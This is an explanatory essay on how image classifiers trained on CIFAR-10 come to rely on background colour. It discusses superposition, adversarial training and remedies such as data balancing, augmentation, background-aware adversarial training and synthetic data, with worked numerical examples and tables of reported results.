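Searching only an adversarially trained network also misses spurious cues that are easy to disturb. For example, the red, green and blue values are exactly equal in the greyscale pictures of CIFAR-10S. A standard network might depend on this cue, but someone searching only the adversarially trained one would probably not find it.

A more general argument against relying on human intuition to understand networks starts from Ilyas and colleagues' shifted-label experiment, which is strong evidence that standard networks use predictive patterns people do not notice. If so, people who inspect a standard network feature by feature may never fully understand it, however good the visualisations become. Methods that make networks robust often make them more readable too, and Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*,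 list several studies in which methods meant to make networks more readable also made them more robust. On this view, it would be better to train readable networks from the start, probably with some loss of accuracy, than to keep trying to explain standard ones by eye.

I think the argument is right about intuition, but non-robust features may still be explainable. Nobody would notice a faint checkerboard in a photograph, yet a list of plus and minus signs describes it completely. Background colour is a different problem, because people recognise it at once and may accept it too readily. For example, blue sky seems a sensible thing for a network to associate with aeroplanes.

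### Superposition and readable neurons

Recent work offers an explanation of why adversarially trained networks are easier to read. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting many features share the same neurons, which researchers call superposition. Each feature is then a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap. If feature *i* has activation *aᵢ* and direction *vᵢ* of length 1, the apparent activation of feature *j* is

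$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The interference with feature *j* is the sum of the other features' activations, each multiplied by its overlap with *j*. It stays small on ordinary pictures, where few features are active at once. But if an attacker activates 50 unrelated features by 0.1 each, and each overlaps with *j* by 0.1, the interference is 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, which may be enough to change the network's answer.

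Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition, where features share neurons, is a major cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one. In small artificial networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. With less sharing, a neuron can respond to only one feature, which would make it easier to interpret.

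They could not measure superposition directly in a real network, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations by adding up a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders approximated the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18s better than those of standard ones, which they took as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but duplicated filters may be one. Carletti and colleagues found more of these in adversarially trained networks, and duplicated activations would also be easier to approximate.

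Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more cautious claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary. In an artificial task, they calculated the best attack from the overlaps between features, and the attacks found by gradient steps closely matched it. They also found the expected patterns in attacks on vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and other image collections.

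Bereska and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated how many features a layer represents from how evenly activation is spread over the dictionary. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced this estimate by up to half in the early layers and increased it up to fourfold in the deep ones. The increase shrank or vanished in narrower versions of the network. Visualisations such as Engstrom and colleagues' use the end of the network, where the number of features can apparently grow, so fewer features per neuron can't be the whole reason that those pictures are readable.

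Superposition is also unrelated to whether a feature belongs to the class. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained small networks to reproduce 100 input features after multiplying 30 of them by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 small ones. The two groups differed only in scale, which also decides what adversarial training favours in the linear theory. If one of the 30 large features had stood for a blue background, the network would have kept it, and a neuron devoted to it would have been readable.

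### Tests that measure reliance

To find out how much a network relies on blue for "aeroplane", researchers have to change the pictures and record the answers. One test changes the colour and keeps the object, for example by moving an aeroplane from a blue background to a green one. Another keeps the colour and changes the object, putting a frog where the aeroplane was. Running both tests on an adversarially trained network and a standard one gives eight figures. The ones in this table are invented to show the calculation:

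| Picture | Adversarially trained network answers "aeroplane" | Standard network answers "aeroplane" |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane on blue | 94% | 97% |
| Aeroplane on green | 74% | 89% |
| Frog on blue | 22% | 9% |
| Frog on green | 2% | 1% |

In the adversarially trained network, changing the background from blue to green lowers the share of "aeroplane" answers by 20 points, whether the object is an aeroplane or a frog. Replacing the aeroplane with a frog has a much larger effect, lowering the share by 72 points on both backgrounds. In the standard network, the effects are 8 points for colour and 88 for the object, so adversarial training has increased reliance on colour by 12 points.

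If a network misclassifies an aeroplane on green, the background may simply have made the aeroplane harder to see. If it calls a frog on blue an aeroplane, it is probably responding to the colour, because poor visibility alone would rarely cause that particular error. The hue and greyscale tests changed the colour but kept the object, and the flat squares had colour but no object. No experiment on CIFAR-10 has tested adversarially trained networks by putting one class's object on another class's colour.

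All four kinds of picture should be composites, so that they have the same cut edges, and the blue and green backgrounds should be equally bright. The colour change has to be much larger than the training budget, because the adversarially trained network has learned to resist smaller ones. The two networks should differ only in whether their training included attacks, and each should be trained several times to show how much the results vary by chance. If both networks relied equally on blue, that reliance would come from the dataset or ordinary training, and adversarial training would only have made the feature easier to see.

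## What more varied data can correct

If blue predicts "aeroplane" only because of which pictures people chose, choosing different pictures could correct this. Adding pictures helps only if it changes how often each class appears against a blue background.

### Counting the exceptions

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 aeroplanes, 700 of them on a blue background, and 1,000 frogs, 100 of them on blue. A classifier that answers "aeroplane" for blue and "frog" for everything else gets 700 aeroplanes and 900 frogs right, or 80% of the images.

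| Dataset | Aeroplanes on blue | Frogs on blue | Accuracy of the blue rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 700 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 80% |
| Doubled from the same source | 1,400 of 2,000 | 200 of 2,000 | 80% |
| Original plus 600 frogs on blue and 600 aeroplanes on other colours | 700 of 1,600 | 700 of 1,600 | 50% |

Doubling the dataset with 2,000 new pictures leaves the rule as accurate as before, while adding 1,200 pictures with the right backgrounds makes it no better than guessing. The doubled dataset does contain more exceptions, such as aeroplanes on grass, from which a network could learn about wings. But when Xiao and colleagues varied the number of training pictures sixteenfold, reliance on backgrounds barely changed.

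Once both classes have the same share of blue, blueness is no longer a useful feature, and in the linear theory adversarial training gives it no weight. Partial balancing is less dependable because under an ℓ2 budget even a weak correlation can leave some weight on blue.

### Augmentation and pre-training

A dataset can become more varied in viewpoint, size and lighting while most of its aeroplanes still appear against the sky. Augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures, often has this limitation because a change such as mirroring keeps the same sky behind the aeroplane.

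Chiu and colleagues tried four common kinds of data augmentation on CIFAR-10. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels, Cutout blanks out a patch, CutMix fills the patch from another picture, and AutoAugment applies learned combinations of simple alterations. Accuracy still varied with background colour after each of them, and also after pre-training on ImageNet. ImageNet's diversity may weaken its own background correlations, but the network then learns CIFAR-10's during fine-tuning. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports conflicting findings on whether robustness gained in pre-training survives fine-tuning.

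Augmentation can also lower accuracy on objects in the corner of a picture. *Corner Cases* pasted ImageNet objects onto random backgrounds and compared two ResNet-50s. Stronger augmentation raised clean accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3%, and raised accuracy on the smallest objects from 8.7% to 13.2% when they were in the centre. When objects were in a corner, however, it lowered accuracy from 7.0% to 4.5% on the smallest and from 46.6% to 36.4% on those half as wide as the picture.

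Chiu and colleagues designed FlowAug to change the style of a picture directly. A generative network encodes each picture as a global code and a local code, which they presume hold colour and style and the object's shape, respectively. FlowAug adds random noise to the global code, or mixes in the global code of another picture, and decodes the result into a new training picture with the original label. They evaluate the method with MacroStd, their measure of how much accuracy varies across background colours within a class.

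| Training of the ResNet-18 | MacroStd, percentage points | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 2.24 | 95.16% |
| Mixup | 2.17 | 95.96% |
| AutoAugment | 2.11 | 95.82% |
| Cutout | 1.91 | 95.94% |
| CutMix | 1.91 | 96.17% |
| FlowAug, noise in the global code | 1.91 | 96.23% |
| The same, with the original pictures added | 1.65 | 96.22% |
| Noise in the local code instead | 1.94 | 95.70% |

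The best result, 1.65, is close to the 1.6 points that the earlier formula gives for chance alone at 96.2% accuracy. FlowAug may therefore have removed most of the real unevenness, although 1.65 is the lowest result from ten versions, which ranged up to 1.99.

It is less clear that varied colour was the reason. Noise in the local code, which is supposed to leave style unchanged, reduced MacroStd almost as much as noise in the global code. Cutout and CutMix, which don't target colour, did equally well. All these networks had ordinary training, so the results don't show whether FlowAug would make an adversarially trained network rely less on colour.

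### Noise outside the object

Another approach keeps the pictures and tells the network where to look. Singla and colleagues call theirs core risk minimisation. Each picture *x* comes with a mask *c* that is 1 on core pixels and 0 elsewhere, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\;L\big(\theta,\;x+z\odot(1-c),\;y\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the random noise *z* affects only the non-core region. The masks come from the crowd workers' judgements of which features are core. If nobody knows the core region of a picture, setting the whole mask to 1 gives ordinary training.

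Singla and colleagues deliberately leave some context available because the object itself may be hidden. For example, the glare of a flame can completely hide a matchstick, but the flame is good evidence that a matchstick is there. A larger σ leaves less of this evidence.

In practice, they drew one noise pattern per picture and left it out of a random half of the batches, because networks otherwise overfitted to the noise. They combined this with a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss in the non-core region, which discourages the network from responding to those pixels. These are the averages for ResNet-50s over four runs:

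| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, noise outside core | Accuracy, noise on core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% |
| Noise | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% |

The gain of almost 12 points came without a loss of clean accuracy. However, the noise training used the same kind of picture as that test. The last column is a fairer check, because a network that does not rely on backgrounds should do badly when noise hides the object. Accuracy there fell, but by little more than the variation between runs.

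Both techniques have a weakness with background colour that these tests would not reveal. Noise with a mean of zero hardly changes an average. If a CIFAR-10 picture has 600 background pixels, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 typically shifts their average blue value by only 0.25/√600, or about 2.6 levels out of 255, so a blue sky becomes grainy but stays blue.

The gradient penalty also does little to discourage dependence on averages. If a score depends on the average of 600 pixels, its gradient at each pixel is 1/600 of what it would be if the score depended equally strongly on that pixel alone. The squared gradients therefore sum to 1/600 of the single-pixel penalty. An ℓ2 attacker has trouble changing average colour for the same reason. The objective allows other kinds of corruption, and replacing each background with a random colour would suit this problem better.

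### Removing the background during adversarial training

Two recent methods build a similar correction into adversarial training. Both start from inverse adversarial examples, pictures altered within a budget to lower the loss, so that the network becomes more confident in the right answer. An earlier method, UIAT, trains a network to respond to an attacked picture as it does to the inverse example.

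Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, found that this extra confidence comes partly from the background. As the inverse alterations grew stronger, UIAT's attention maps overlapped more with the background but no more with the object than those of ordinary adversarial training. Their remedy, DHAT, runs the network on the background alone and subtracts the resulting class scores:

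$$\check z^{*}=\check z-\check z_{B}$$

Here *ž* denotes the scores of the inverse example and *ž*_B those of its background. Training then moves the model's response to the attacked picture towards the corrected scores. A second loss term pushes the inverse example's scores away from the direction of the background scores.

Full subtraction treats all context as harmful. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the backgrounds from 50 pictures in each ImageNet class. Many classes lost accuracy, while others hardly changed and some improved. For one picture of a snowplough, DHAT's confidence was 70.4%, compared with 90.4% for their own method, HICAT. HICAT subtracts only a fraction *w* of the background scores. Choosing *w* for each picture gave 54.56% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.73% for one value per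 class and 52.99% for a fixed value of ½.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIAT | 82.94% | 52.17% | 7.92 points |
| DHAT | 83.95% | 53.10% | 3.51 points |
| HICAT | 85.92% | 54.56% | 2.86 points |

These results are for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The robust gap is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set, both measured with a ten-step attack. Zhang, Weng and colleagues treat a large gap as a sign that the network relies on spurious features. That holds for details memorised from individual training pictures, but not for the sky, which predicts "aeroplane" equally well in the test set. So the table is good evidence of less overfitting, but weak evidence of less reliance on colour.

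Both methods can also mistake background for foreground, because by default they separate the two with Grad-CAM, which marks the regions that most influence a network's answer. If that network recognises aeroplanes by the sky, the methods treat the sky as foreground and don't correct for it. Using outlines from SAM, a general segmentation model, avoids this problem and raised HICAT's robust accuracy to 56.10%.

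HICAT's choice of *w* can protect the sky as well. A separate classifier sees each picture twice, once unaltered and once with noise in place of the object. With *d* for the drop in its confidence in the correct class, Luo and colleagues score the background as

$$b=\frac{d}{|d|+\xi},\qquad w\approx\frac{1-b}{2}$$

where ξ is a constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the confidence for an aeroplane falls from 95% to 60% when the aeroplane disappears. The sky alone is then enough for 60% confidence, which suggests heavy reliance on it. But *d* is positive, so if ξ is small, *b* is close to 1, *w* is close to 0 and the sky's contribution stays. The method treats a background as harmful only if the classifier becomes more confident without the object.

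Neither paper measured how the networks respond to colour or tested them on CIFAR-10 pictures with changed backgrounds. HICAT's main finding, that some context is worth keeping, also comes from test pictures where the usual context still holds. Snow helps to identify a snowplough in those pictures, but it would not help with a snowplough parked in a depot in July.

### Synthetic pictures and the colour link

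Adversarial training now often uses far more pictures than CIFAR-10 contains. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* describes the standard recipe, in which a diffusion model generates between 1 million and 50 million training pictures by removing noise step by step. A wide residual network trained this way reached 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy, and a vision transformer reached 94.35% and 71.31%.

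The recipe trains the diffusion model only on CIFAR-10's own pictures, so most of the aeroplanes it generates are presumably also in the sky, though nobody appears to have counted the background colours in these synthetic sets. If 70% of the generated aeroplanes and 10% of the generated frogs are on blue, the blue rule is right 80% of the time, however many pictures the model produces.

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), a classifier trained to recognise which collection a picture came from was right 82.0% of the time on real pictures and 77.6% on pictures from diffusion models trained on those collections. The generated pictures had therefore kept most of what set the collections apart, although the test did not measure the link between colour and class.

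A generator might even strengthen the link between colour and class. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) cites findings that generative models produce too many common kinds of picture and too few rare ones. If a generator produced the exceptions in the counting example at half their original rate, 82% of its aeroplanes and 5% of its frogs would be on blue, and the blue rule would be right 89% of the time. Zhang, Liang and colleagues also added generated pictures to the training data over several rounds and tested standard classifiers. On Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes with strong spurious cues, the classifiers' reliance on those cues tended to fall. However, the pictures came from Stable Diffusion, a general text-to-image model trained on far more than Hard ImageNet, so the result may not apply to a generator trained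 only on CIFAR-10.

Generating synthetic pictures of the missing combinations can also break the link. *DDB* (2025) edits selected regions of real pictures to produce rare combinations, then filters out failed edits. *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024) generates new pictures from the regions that a classifier wrongly attends to, without needing labels for the spurious attribute.

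*From Fake to Real* (2023) warns, however, that a network trained on a mix of real and synthetic pictures can learn to tell them apart. Suppose the 1,200 added pictures in the counting example are all synthetic. Blue still predicts "aeroplane" with 80% accuracy among the real pictures, but it always predicts "frog" among the synthetic ones. A network that can distinguish the two kinds could apply the right rule to each and get 2,800 of 3,200 pictures right, or 87.5%, without recognising any objects. The paper proposes pre-training on balanced synthetic pictures and then training on real ones. Adversarial training might also help, because the traces a generator leaves are probably easier to disturb than a blue background, but this seems to be untested.

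### What each remedy has to know

All these remedies depend on an assumption about which cues are spurious, because the training data can't show which ones are. As Alavi (2026) explains in *Peel, Don't Whack*, two causal models can produce exactly the same training pictures and labels but differ in which feature will keep predicting the label elsewhere.

| Remedy | What someone has to supply | What it can leave in place |
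|---|---|---|
| Balanced collection or editing | The name of the cue, and pictures of the missing combinations | Every other cue |
| Greyscale conversion | The judgement that hue is dispensable | Brightness and texture |
| FlowAug | The assumption that global style is irrelevant to the class | Cues in the local code |
| Core risk minimisation | A mask of the core region for each picture | The average colour of the background |
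| DHAT | A map of the background, and the assumption that all of it is harmful | Background that the map marks as object |
| HICAT | A map of the background, and a test of whether it helps | Background that passes the test |

Balancing the background colours in CIFAR-10 would first require labelling the training pictures by background colour. It would also leave the objects' colours unchanged, so red would still suggest "truck".

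Correcting one cue can even make some pictures harder. In Alavi's linear model, each cue agrees with the label independently with a fixed probability *p* and gets a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose the core feature points to the right class 90% of the time, blue 95% and brightness 80%. Their weights are then about 2.2, 2.9 and 1.4. A picture's total adds the weights of the cues that point to the right class and subtracts the others, and the model is right if the total is positive. Balancing a cue reduces its weight to zero. When the core feature points the right way, the totals are:

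| Picture | Nothing balanced | Brightness balanced | Blue balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and brightness both fit the class | 6.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Only brightness fits | 0.6 | −0.7 | 3.6 |
| Only blue fits | 3.8 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Neither fits | −2.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 |

An aeroplane on pale concrete is bright but not blue. The model classifies it correctly at first, because brightness and the core feature together outweigh the missing blue. Balancing the data for brightness makes the model misclassify it. Balancing for blue instead lets the model classify every group correctly, even though brightness keeps its weight. Alavi proves that balancing more cues never reduces worst-group performance in this model, but it can reduce performance on a particular group.

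Alavi also trained ResNet-18s to tell CIFAR-10 cats from dogs after adding a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. As predicted, covering different combinations of the four reduced accuracy for some groups but did not reduce worst-group accuracy. These networks had ordinary training, so the experiment doesn't test how adversarial training redistributes reliance among the remaining cues.

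Automatic editing adds another source of error, because an editor that changes the background may also damage the object. Alavi calculates how many such mistakes can occur before the linear model fails on some group. In this example, the limit is 12.5% of the training pictures when only blue is balanced, and 50% when brightness is balanced too.
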